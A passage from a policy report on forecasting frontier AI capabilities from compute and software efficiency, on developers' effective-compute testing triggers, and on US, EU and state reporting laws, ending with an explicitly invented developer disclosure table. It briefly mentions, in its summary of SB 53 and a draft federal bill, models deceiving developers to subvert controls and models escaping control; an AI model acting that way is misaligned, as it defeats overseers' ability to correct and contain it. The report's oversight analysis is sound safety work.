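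Zhang and colleagues put the upper limit of what developers achieve with 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training compute at 83 per cent on a test of following instructions and 54 per cent on hard maths problems. They drew each limit so that 98 per cent of models from one period fell below it, then checked it against models from the next. The share of later models below the limit differed from 98 per cent by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a limit that ignored compute. Including compute improved the forecast, but much of the accuracy came from looking only a few months ahead. They tested the limits only within the range of compute already in their data, so the results provide little evidence about a run larger than any before it.

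Longer forecasts are much less precise. Ho and colleagues estimated that frontier capability was growing by 0.55 units a year on their original scale, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. When they extended the trend to October 2028 and converted it into time horizons, their central estimate was 17 weeks, with a much wider range of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

The public data needed to improve these forecasts are disappearing. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined the public record for 62 selected models up to August 2026. Only seven had both a training compute estimate and a METR time horizon. Compute estimates were missing for 19 of the 27 closed models, including every closed model from 2026. All 35 open-weight models had compute estimates, but none had a time horizon. The sample is incomplete, but it shows that data are scarcest for the recent closed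 models that evaluators most need to forecast.

Changes to the tests also complicate prediction. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured on both the old and new versions of its time-horizon tests. A doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to an increase by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. Anyone who combined results from the two versions into one trend line without adjustment would mistake part of that difference for faster progress.

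### Predicting a single dangerous skill

An average over many tests can rise smoothly while individual skills improve in jumps. Suppose a cyberattack takes 20 steps and a failure at any one of them ends it. A model that completes each step 80 per cent of the time will succeed in about 1 per cent of attacks. At 95 per cent per step it will succeed in 36 per cent, and at 98 per cent per step in 67 per cent. An evaluator who counted only completed attacks would see almost no successes and then a sudden jump, while one who scored each step would see steady improvement.

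Training choices also affect some skills more than others. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold gap in efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles on MMLU-Pro, and a 186-fold gap on a test of hard maths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better at programming than their overall capability predicted, but worse at working out where photographs were taken. Two models with the same ECI can therefore pose different risks.

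Researchers have found some ways to get earlier warning of particular skills. Fine-tuning on a task makes the skill appear in less capable models than it otherwise would. Snell and colleagues used this effect in 2024, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings. Using only small models, they could predict whether a skill would appear in models trained with up to 4 times as much compute. At recent growth rates, the training compute of the largest models increases that much in roughly a year, though better software could bring the skill sooner.

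Another approach is to look for signs inside the model. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) used an earlier change in language models' internal workings to predict when they would develop induction heads, small mechanisms that help them continue repeated patterns. The method raised no false alarms in 18 runs that the researchers had altered to prevent the capability from appearing. With so few runs, the actual rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 15 per cent. Designing a pathogen is also far more complicated than continuing a pattern, and nobody knows which internal changes would precede a model's ability to do it.

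For many dangerous skills, the most important measure is how much more harm a person could do with the model's help. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that experiments with people can take months, while new models arrive much faster. It proposes using results for older models to estimate how scores on public benchmarks relate to this added harm, with separate predictors for areas such as biology and hacking. An evaluator starting from the inputs would have to predict the benchmark scores and then use them to predict the harm, so the errors from both steps would add up.

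### Effective compute in developers' policies

Three leading developers have used effective compute to decide when to test their models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) required tests for warning signs of dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) promised evaluations "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs", as quoted by thezvi in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

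These intervals can be converted into ECI points with Cunningham and colleagues' slope, and into months with an assumed growth rate:

| Policy | Increase in effective compute | ECI points | Months if effective compute grows 12-fold a year | Months if it grows 30-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2 times | 4.5 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4 times | 9.0 | 6.7 | 4.9 |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6 times | 11.6 | 8.7 | 6.3 |

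A rule of this kind can also require tests before a training run ends. If the finished model will have 12 times the effective compute of the last one tested, a doubling rule requires tests when the run is about 17, 33 and 67 per cent complete, while a sixfold rule requires one at the halfway point.

Newer policies put more weight on capabilities and on developers' arguments for safety. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July says the company can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. It requires Risk Reports that assess capabilities, threats and safeguards together. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on three categories of capability, including biological and chemical ones.

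Anthropic's 2026 policy still uses effective compute to help define a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. In the policy's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the pace would mean fitting two such years into one, an increase of about 81-fold. To count, the pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic saw over at least three model generations without significant help from AI, and automated research must plausibly have caused much of the increase.

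### A monitoring routine

An evaluator could combine forecasts based on the inputs with two levels of testing. The evaluator would run quick automated tests after each doubling of effective compute. They would run a full evaluation, with expert testers and the best available tools, after each fourfold increase, or sooner if the quick tests gave a worrying result.

| What to watch | How often | What should prompt a quick test |
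|---|---|---|
| Training compute at each stage | Before each large run, then monthly | Effective compute reaches twice that of the last model tested |
| Software efficiency, measured against the previous recipe | With each new recipe, and at least quarterly | Efficiency gains and extra compute together reach the same doubling |
| Training data | Whenever the mixture changes | A large new source in a dangerous field, such as virology |
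| Post-training, tools and inference budgets | Monthly | A new method or tool that clearly improves performance |
| Research compute and AI's share of research | Quarterly | A sharp rise, which should also shorten the other intervals |

The evaluator also has to allow for errors and unmeasured gains. Suppose that reported compute could be 30 per cent too low, software efficiency could be twice the estimate, and new post-training methods or tools could improve the model as much as a fivefold increase in compute would. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed in 2023 were worth more than a fivefold increase. If all three errors were this large at once, the model's effective compute would be 13 times the estimate. If they are independent, combining them on a logarithmic scale gives a more likely margin of about a factor of 6.

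Mertens and colleagues' results suggest a similar margin. If the 41-fold spread in efficiency is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, a model at the 90th percentile is about 6.4 times as efficient as the median. The same calculation gives nearly 14 times for hard maths, so a margin based on general ability could be much too small for a particular skill.

With a test at every doubling and a sixfold margin, the quick tests would have to trigger a warning while a model was still a factor of 12 in effective compute below the danger level. That is about 16 ECI points, or a year's progress at the growth rate in the earlier example. Anthropic's first policy seems to have left a smaller margin. A commenter on *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* understood the policy's safety buffer to be at least sixfold. With tests up to a factor of 4 apart, that would leave only a factor of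 1.5 for everything else, which one good post-training technique could use up.

A wide margin will cause false alarms, but a false alarm in a quick test only leads to an extra full evaluation, while a missed warning could leave a dangerous model without safeguards. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports a similar judgement by Biderman and colleagues, who argued that forecasters predicting which texts a model will memorise should prioritise catching as many true cases as possible.

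After each test, the evaluator should compare the result with the forecast. In Pimpale and colleagues' comparison, the better forecasting methods were typically off by 8 to 12 percentage points. If a model beats its forecast by much more than that, the evaluator may be missing an input, such as a teacher model, a new source of data or a better training method. The evaluator should then ask the developer for an explanation and test more often until it understands the gap.

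A forecast can be compared with a result only if both refer to the same test conditions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, with Pimpale and colleagues' simple software and 62 per cent with the best public software. Their forecasts for January 2026 were 54 per cent with simple software and 87 per cent with the best. An evaluator who compared a result from one with a forecast for the other could easily mistake the difference in software for a breakthrough or a stall.

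### Fixed dates and evaluators inside the developer

Testing every three months is simpler, because the evaluator needs no figures for compute or software. It also catches gains from tools and post-training that a compute trigger would miss. But it provides less protection when progress is faster, because models improve more between tests. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a model gains about 4 ECI points in three months. If training compute grows fourfold and software efficiency 28-fold, as in the earlier calculation for Anthropic, the gain is almost 8 points. It would be safer to test after three months or a doubling of effective compute, whichever comes first.

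A compute trigger depends on information that outsiders rarely have but that an evaluator working inside the developer could collect. Such an evaluator could see how much compute each run used, compare old and new training recipes, and test models before release. METR could include unreleased models in its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration only because it had this kind of access.

Anthropic's plans for automated research, described in its 2026 policy, include keeping central logs of all critical AI development activities and using AI to search them for security threats and other problems. An evaluator could also use these logs to see when a team changed its data or moved chips to a new project. The public would probably see much less, since the policy allows Anthropic to remove sensitive details about its training methods from published Risk Reports.

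Better information would also reduce the safety margin. Suppose an embedded evaluator knew the training compute exactly, could measure software efficiency to within 25 per cent, and could test the developer's best internal tools, leaving only a twofold allowance for later improvements. Combined in the same way as before, these errors give a margin of about 2 instead of 6. With a test at every doubling, the alarm would have to sound about 9 ECI points below the danger level instead of 16, so there would be fewer false alarms.

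An evaluator inside one developer couldn't warn of a breakthrough at another, however, so governments would still need comparable figures from every leading developer.

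## What do laws now require developers to report?

Getting comparable figures from every leading developer would probably require a legal duty to report. In 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed making developers report on their training plans every quarter, but President Trump revoked the order behind that proposal four months later. The laws that American states have passed since then mainly require developers to report safety plans and serious incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers to document much more about compute, data and architecture, but they have to hand over most of that information only if a regulator requests it.

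### The US order of 2023 and the proposed quarterly reports

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to security, the economy or public health. The order also covered anyone who owned or acquired a very large computing cluster. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts the model threshold at 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies to prepare industry for national defence.

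Commerce began by sending a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models, according to the proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). Based partly on that survey, the law firm WSGR expected Commerce to ask in future about current and planned models, computing clusters, hardware capacity, cybersecurity and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. The survey answers are confidential under the Defense Production Act, so outsiders don't know what Commerce learned.

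In September 2024 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to make the reports regular. Its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), describes the survey as a pilot. Under the proposal, a company would have had to notify the bureau every quarter if it was doing either of these things or planned to within six months:

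- training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations
- acquiring or building a cluster with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second

A cluster would need about 101,000 H100s to reach that speed in the 16-bit format that Meta used for Llama 3.1, or half as many in an 8-bit format. The proposal didn't specify which format to use. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster exactly at the threshold would perform 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. Meta's 2024 run used 16,384 H100s and about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, so it would have fallen below both thresholds. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

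The quarterly notice itself would have been a short email. The bureau would then have sent questions, which the company had 30 days to answer, with 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and 7 to clarify one. A company that stopped such work would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters. The questions had to cover four subjects:

- current and planned training, and how the company protects it from interference
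- who owns and holds the model weights, and how the company secures them
- the results of tests for dangerous capabilities
- other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security

The bureau could have added questions about training data or software efficiency, but the proposal didn't require it to. The bureau estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year across all the companies, or about 330 hours each if there were 15.

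The duty to report plans was the most useful part for forecasting. A notice due on 15 April would have covered activities planned up to 15 October. Since leading training runs usually last two to four months, the government would often have known about a run before it began.

The proposal defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it didn't say whether to add together the operations used in different stages. If a developer used 7 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training and 6 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total would exceed the threshold, but neither stage would do so alone.

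The proposal specified no penalty of its own. Under the Defense Production Act, a person who wilfully refuses to provide required information can face a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Three days later, he told his advisers to identify actions taken under it that conflicted with his new policy, according to the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain*. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the Commerce rule as proposed but not final (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). The Defense Production Act still exists, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the government could use it to require companies to share information privately. A future president could therefore try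 to revive the scheme without a new law.

### What the European AI Act requires

The EU's rules cover companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, the basic duties start at about 10²³ FLOP. Heavier duties apply above 10²⁵ FLOP, and to smaller models designated as a systemic risk by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. In May 2026 Epoch AI listed three models above 10²⁶ FLOP and about 15 between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, so the EU threshold covers far more models than the American one would have.

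The Act and its voluntary Code of Practice send different information to different readers:

| Information | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a model meets the compute threshold | Commission | Within two weeks of meeting it, or of knowing that the model will |
| Technical documentation | AI Office and national authorities | On request |
| Information about the model's abilities and limits | Companies that build products on it | When they need it to use the model |
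| Summary of training content | Public | When the model goes on the market |
| Report on the model's risks, under the Code | AI Office | Usually by the model's release |
| Serious incidents | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Within 2 to 15 days under the Code |

The two-week deadline can start before training ends, because developers plan their chip use in advance and can calculate the expected compute. The notice resembles the Commerce proposal in this respect, but developers file it once for each model, whereas the proposal would have required a report every quarter. The Commission's own rules for counting compute leave out exploratory research and the training of teacher models.

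Annex XI of the Act lists what the technical documentation must contain. It includes:

- the model's architecture and number of parameters
- the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them
- the type, origin and amount of data, and how the developer obtained, selected and filtered them
- the training compute, training time and other details of the training
- the model's known or estimated energy consumption

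Developers must provide further documentation for models that pose systemic risk, including evaluation results and a description of adaptations such as fine-tuning. Together, these items cover most of what an evaluator would need to know about a finished model. The energy figure can't always be used to check the compute figure, because a developer that doesn't know the energy used may estimate it from the compute. The two figures would then agree even if the compute figure were wrong.

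The Code of Practice turns this list into a standard Model Documentation Form. The form marks which items are for the AI Office, which for national authorities and which for companies that build on the model. The developer fills it in and keeps it up to date, but sends the items for the AI Office and national authorities only when the AI Office requests them. National authorities must make their requests through the AI Office, and only when necessary for their work.

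The AI Office could build a comparable record of compute, data and methods if it asked every leading developer for the form after each major release. If it asked only after an incident, the form would help explain what happened but give no warning. CSIS notes that the Act requires developers to keep compliance documents for ten years, so the AI Office could still reconstruct part of the record later.

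The public summary of training content gives much less detail. In the Commission's template, developers report the amount of text by choosing one of three ranges, the highest being more than 10 trillion tokens. Meta's 15.6 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 would fall in that range, and so would a dataset of 100 trillion, so the summary can't show whether the largest datasets are still growing. Developers also report their main sources of data and their use of synthetic data, including data created for distillation. This could reveal a change of strategy that a token count would miss.

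*Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that signed the Code's chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign and must show in another way that it complies with the Act. The Commission has warned that companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information, including about changes to their models.

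In their reports to the AI Office, signatories must describe in general terms how they developed a model and how it differs from their earlier ones. They must also describe how they have used the model and expect to use it, including in developing other models. The AI Office receives these reports without having to request them, unlike the technical documentation. But a company could meet the Code's requirement for a description without stating what share of its research AI performs or how much compute it spends on experiments.

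The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. Companies have two days to report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including the theft of model weights) and ten for a death. They have 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Until they resolve an incident, they must send an update at least every four weeks.

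Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, require changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

Even these powers may not cover models that a company uses only internally. CSET notes that the Act may not cover internal use outside the EU. An American developer could therefore use a new model to speed up its research for months before the Act's duties clearly applied.

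### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. That total includes compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other major changes to an existing model, so the law avoids the Commerce proposal's uncertainty about separate stages. Developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year count as "large" and have stricter duties.

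Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, protect model weights and work with outside experts. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report on it, including a summary of their risk assessments. The law uses training compute to determine which developers it covers, but it doesn't require them to publish how much compute they used.

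Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These include deaths or injuries caused by a loss of control over a model, and cases where a model deceives its developer to subvert its controls. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

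SB 53 also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of frontier models. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer and the office agree on another reasonable schedule. They could give the state information about a powerful model before its release, but they summarise the developer's view of the risk. The law doesn't say that they must include the model's training compute, its use in research or the efficiency of new methods.

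The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and it also applies when a large developer breaks its own published framework. A developer can choose whether to include a threshold for AI-driven acceleration like the one in Anthropic's safety policy, but if it does, it must follow whatever procedure the framework attaches to that threshold.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must register with the state by then. The registration portal is already open, according to The Paypers, a trade publication. These developers will also have to publish safety frameworks and reports on their models. A new state office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust, will supervise them, and a research centre at Binghamton University will help it review the frameworks and evaluate advanced systems. Penalties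 can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state can also act against a company that fails to register, though a spokesperson didn't explain how.

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, has similar requirements but adds mandatory outside audits. The three laws differ most in how quickly companies must report incidents and in whether they need an outside evaluator:

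| Requirement | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent evaluation | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one | Mandatory |

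The Illinois requirement goes further than California's and New York's laws. CSIS reports that both states considered mandatory outside evaluation but removed it before their laws were final. Because the Illinois audits check whether a developer follows its safety framework, they wouldn't necessarily give the state regular figures on inputs, though an auditor might see the developer's training records.

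Lawmakers have also struggled to define which models to cover. A previous version of RAISE would have covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, apparently in response to DeepSeek-R1, but the final law dropped this test. A pending Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would cover developers that spent more than $5 million in compute on a model and more than $100 million on developing models over the previous 12 months. CSIS thinks the annual figure could include the cost of the hundreds of experiments behind an apparently cheap model. The bill would be unusual in taking account of more than a model's own training, but it would do so only to decide which developers to regulate.

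Outsiders can have trouble telling which developers a compute threshold covers. Using Epoch AI's public estimates, CSIS concluded that SB 53 and RAISE would in practice cover only OpenAI and xAI. But The Paypers names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies that must register in New York, and Kodama and Chen list Anthropic and Google among those subject to California's law. The public estimates are probably incomplete because closed developers publish little about recent models. If developers had to publish their total compute, outsiders could tell which had crossed the threshold, assuming the reported figures were accurate.

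### The federal government's voluntary approach

The Trump administration wants a national framework that would replace many state AI laws. In December 2025 the president created a task force to challenge such laws in court and ordered officials to consider withholding some federal funds from states with "onerous" rules. In the same order, he told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national standard for AI reporting and transparency that would override conflicting state laws.

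The FCC isn't due to consider whether to adopt a federal reporting standard until 90 days after the Commerce Department identifies the state laws it considers onerous. That review was due on 11 March 2026, but Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in late April that Commerce had neither completed nor announced it. The order doesn't specify what the standard would require, so the standard could add to the information that states collect or replace their requirements with weaker ones.

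The administration briefly considered stronger oversight after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026. The model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would require companies to prove models safe before releasing them.

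The order Trump issued in June made participation voluntary instead. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*, a law firm's summary, explains that developers can give the government access to covered models during a 30-day period before release. The order rules out mandatory licensing or approval. A classified set of benchmarks will determine which models it covers, so coverage depends on what a model can do rather than how much compute went into it.

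The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, also has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their models before release. These agreements may give federal testers better information about a particular model than any of the state laws do. But they are voluntary, and they are meant to test capabilities and national security risks, not to collect regular figures on compute or research.

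Several bills in Congress would go further, including one that Anthropic drafted and shared with legislators. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private draft based on a framework that Anthropic published in June. That framework covers developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual research spending on AI exceeds $1 billion. Unlike California's revenue test for large developers, the research spending test would cover a company that invested heavily before it earned much revenue.

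Under the draft, developers would have to test models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, and report major incidents to Commerce. Evaluators registered with Commerce would regularly review each company and its models, and would have 72 hours to report certain imminent risks. Commerce could ask a federal judge in Washington to block a model that posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

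The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Companies would then have fewer sets of rules to follow, but regulators would get less information unless the federal rules required companies to report at least as much as the state laws they replaced.

### Which inputs do the laws collect?

The table shows what each set of rules requires developers to report about the inputs to AI capability. "Threshold only" means that compute helps determine whether a law applies, but developers don't have to publish the figure.

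| Law | Training compute | Data | Architecture | Post-training | Experimental compute | AI-led research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce proposal (not in force) | Runs above 10²⁶, including planned ones | Not specified | Not specified | Counts as training | Large clusters, but not how much they are used for experiments | Not specified |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Notice at 10²⁵; details on request | Public summary; details on request | General description in Code reports; details on request | General description in Code reports; details on request | No | General description in Code reports |
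| California SB 53 | Threshold only | No | No | Counts towards the threshold | No | Summaries of risk from internal use, but no measure of AI's contribution |
| New York RAISE Act | Threshold only | No | No | No separate figure | No | No measure of AI's contribution |
| Illinois SB 315 | Threshold only | No | No | No separate figure | No | No measure of AI's contribution |

The EU collects the most information, but its rules apply to individual models. Suppose an American developer with $2 billion in revenue trains its largest model yet with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It uses the model in its own research for six months, then releases it in both the United States and the EU. SB 53 wouldn't apply because the model was trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The European Commission would receive a notice and could request the technical documentation. Neither California nor the Commission would automatically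 learn how much compute the developer had spent on experiments, even if it was ten times as much as the final run.

CSET concluded in January 2026 that existing transparency laws, including the EU's Code and SB 53, did not focus on signs that AI was automating AI research. Its report suggests examining how companies divide research spending, whom they hire, which tasks they give to AI, how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones and how quickly their training methods improve. It also suggests asking researchers for their impressions.

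The laws still don't require developers to report regular figures for any of these. The closest requirements are California's summaries of internal risk and the Code's descriptions of how companies use their models. A regulator might learn from them that a company was relying heavily on AI in its research, but couldn't calculate whether that reliance had doubled in six months or compare one company with another.

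The documentation the EU requires could fill part of the gap. If the AI Office collected training compute and evaluation results for several of a developer's successive models, it could estimate how fast the developer's software was improving. Like any estimate from released models, this one would have weaknesses, including missing teacher compute and changing benchmarks. It would also arrive late. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration relied on unreleased models and internal data, and none of the laws in the table would have required Anthropic to provide all of this.

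CSET's conclusion therefore still holds for the laws passed since it wrote and those due to take effect. Illinois's audits could reveal more about internal research, but only if auditors need that information to judge a company's safety practices. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, still listed fully automated AI research among the challenges California had to address.

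Employees may be the quickest legal source of such information. SB 53 protects risk-management staff in California who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if their employer hasn't broken the law. CSET thinks protections of this kind are valuable because most whistleblower laws deal mainly with illegal conduct. Under SB 53, one of these employees could tell the state's attorney general that AI was taking over research faster than the company could supervise it, if they had reasonable cause to believe that this created such a danger. The attorney general would get this warning only if an employee was willing to come forward.

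## What would developers have to report for tracking to work?

Five groups published proposals in 2026 for what developers should disclose about AI-driven research. Most wanted to know whether AI is speeding up its own development, so the disclosures they proposed are more useful for detecting an acceleration than for showing when a model needs new tests.

CSET published its indicators in January and marked which ones were most valuable and easiest to collect. In March, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) described 14 metrics and rated each for feasibility and commercial sensitivity. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, published its recommendations in August, after more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to pace automated AI development. In September, Cunningham and colleagues listed data they thought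 companies could feasibly publish.

The fifth group, the advocacy organisation Americans for Responsible Innovation, wants mandatory reports. Its August blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), would require developers to file confidential quarterly disclosures with the federal government on how far they have automated their research. According to DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026), the group proposed a framework in October for disclosing how companies use AI to develop new models.

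The table compares the other four lists, with the fields grouped by their main use.

| Use | Field | Cunningham and colleagues | Chan and colleagues | CSET | IFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling tests | Training compute | For each new model, including post-training | Company totals by activity | No | Company totals by activity |
| Scheduling tests | Training data | Spending only | No | Spending only | Yes |
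| Scheduling tests | Gap between internal and public models | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Measuring software progress | Compute needed for a fixed result | At several scales | For a given test score | For a given training loss | Effective compute, broken down by cause |
| Warning of acceleration | Research spending | Total, and by input | Compute's share | By input | No |
| Warning of acceleration | Research staff | By role and seniority | By team and seniority | Hiring patterns | Changes over time |
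| Warning of acceleration | Work that AI does | Share of advances that AI produced | Staff time, permissions and role in major decisions | Size and difficulty of tasks | Size and difficulty of tasks |

### Fields for scheduling tests

An evaluator needs to know each model's training compute and get advance notice of large runs in order to schedule tests. Chan and colleagues note that many leading companies stopped disclosing pre-training compute in 2024. None of the four lists includes planned runs, although the US Commerce Department's abandoned proposal did. Developers could easily report these plans, since Chan and colleagues point out that pre-training requires months of planning and reserved hardware.

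An evaluator also needs to know when a developer starts using a stronger model internally. A quarterly report could arrive almost three months late, so Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes requiring developers to disclose material changes within four business days. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would, according to IFP, require reports on internal models that have shown, without prompting, that they can materially speed up or automate AI research.

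### Fields that warn of acceleration

The most important missing figure is how much inference compute developers use for research. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish their spending on this compute by research area and over time, along with their experimental compute, staff and total research spending. They also ask each company to build a price index for its mix of inputs.

Spending doesn't show whether AI is making research decisions or just writing code. CSET suggests comparing the compute used for experiments designed mainly by AI with the compute used for those designed mainly by people. It also suggests estimating the share of improvements for which AI would deserve first authorship. A company that laid off junior research engineers while hiring research scientists might expect to automate the engineers' work soon.

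Another question is whether more AI labour would help if experimental compute stayed the same. Cunningham and colleagues would ideally randomly assign labour and compute to research teams, but this would be expensive. A much cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If they expected little extra progress from more researchers alone, that would suggest compute was the bottleneck.

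Chan and colleagues warn that most such metrics measure automation that has already happened, and that a small change in them can matter a great deal. If AI did its share of the research instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, raising AI's share from 90 to 98 per cent of the original working time would increase the speed-up from 10 times to 50 times. A regulator waiting for a large jump in the percentage would miss that increase.

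### A fixed reference task

Developers could measure software progress most directly by repeating the same training task each year and reporting how much compute it took. Three of the lists come close to this. Chan and colleagues propose tracking the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given test score. CSET suggests using a fixed training loss, and says some companies have begun to measure progress this way. Cunningham and colleagues ask for efficiency estimates at several scales.

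A reference task could work like this:

1. An agency chooses a target, such as a particular loss on a fixed set of text that developers haven't trained on.
2. The developer uses its current training recipe to find the least compute that reaches the target.
3. It reports that compute in FLOP.
4. A year later it repeats the task with its new recipe. If the compute has fallen by half, its software is twice as efficient at that task.

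Developers would have to measure loss per character, because they divide text into tokens differently. They would also have to report FLOP instead of training time, and either leave out teacher models or count the teachers' compute.

Developers should run at least one much larger task as well as a small one, because efficiency gains can differ with scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pre-training efficiency has improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier, which compound to 3.4-fold and 15.6-fold over three years. Developers could run the larger task once with their own data and once with a fixed public dataset, to show how much of the gain depends on better data.

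A separate task could cover post-training, with every developer starting from the same public model. Chan and colleagues suggest that focusing on post-training could reduce the cost of measuring efficiency. But an efficiency figure would not reflect changes in the highest score a method can reach. Khatri and colleagues found such ceilings in reinforcement learning.

### A sample report

Here is what an invented developer might report in July 2027:

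| Field | Year to June 2026 | Year to June 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training compute of largest model | 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Post-training compute of that model | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| First internal use of that model | April 2026 | March 2027 |
| Next large pre-training run | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, from November 2026 | 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days, from 1 October 2027 |
| Small reference task, own data | 1 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
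| Large reference task, own data | 1 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²² FLOP |
| Large reference task, fixed public data | 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP | 8 × 10²² FLOP |
| Spending on training and experiments | $3.0 billion | $5.0 billion |
| Spending on research staff | $1.5 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Spending on inference for research | $0.1 billion | $1.0 billion |

Pre-training compute doubled and the developer's software became four times as efficient on the large task, so effective pre-training compute rose about eightfold. That corresponds to a gain of 13.5 ECI points, using Cunningham and colleagues' slope. An evaluator who runs a full evaluation after every fourfold increase should already have run one.

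The two tasks also show that the software gain depends on scale. It was twofold on the small task and fourfold on the large one, which took 1,000 times as much compute in the first year. If the gain doubled again over the next thousandfold increase in compute, it would be eightfold at the scale of the developer's largest model. Effective compute would then have risen 16-fold, which corresponds to 18 ECI points. An evaluator who had seen only the small task would have estimated a rise of only 9 points.

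With the public dataset, the large task needed half as much compute as the year before. Better data probably accounts for the other factor of 2, though gains from data and training methods can overlap, as they did in Patel and Han's experiment.

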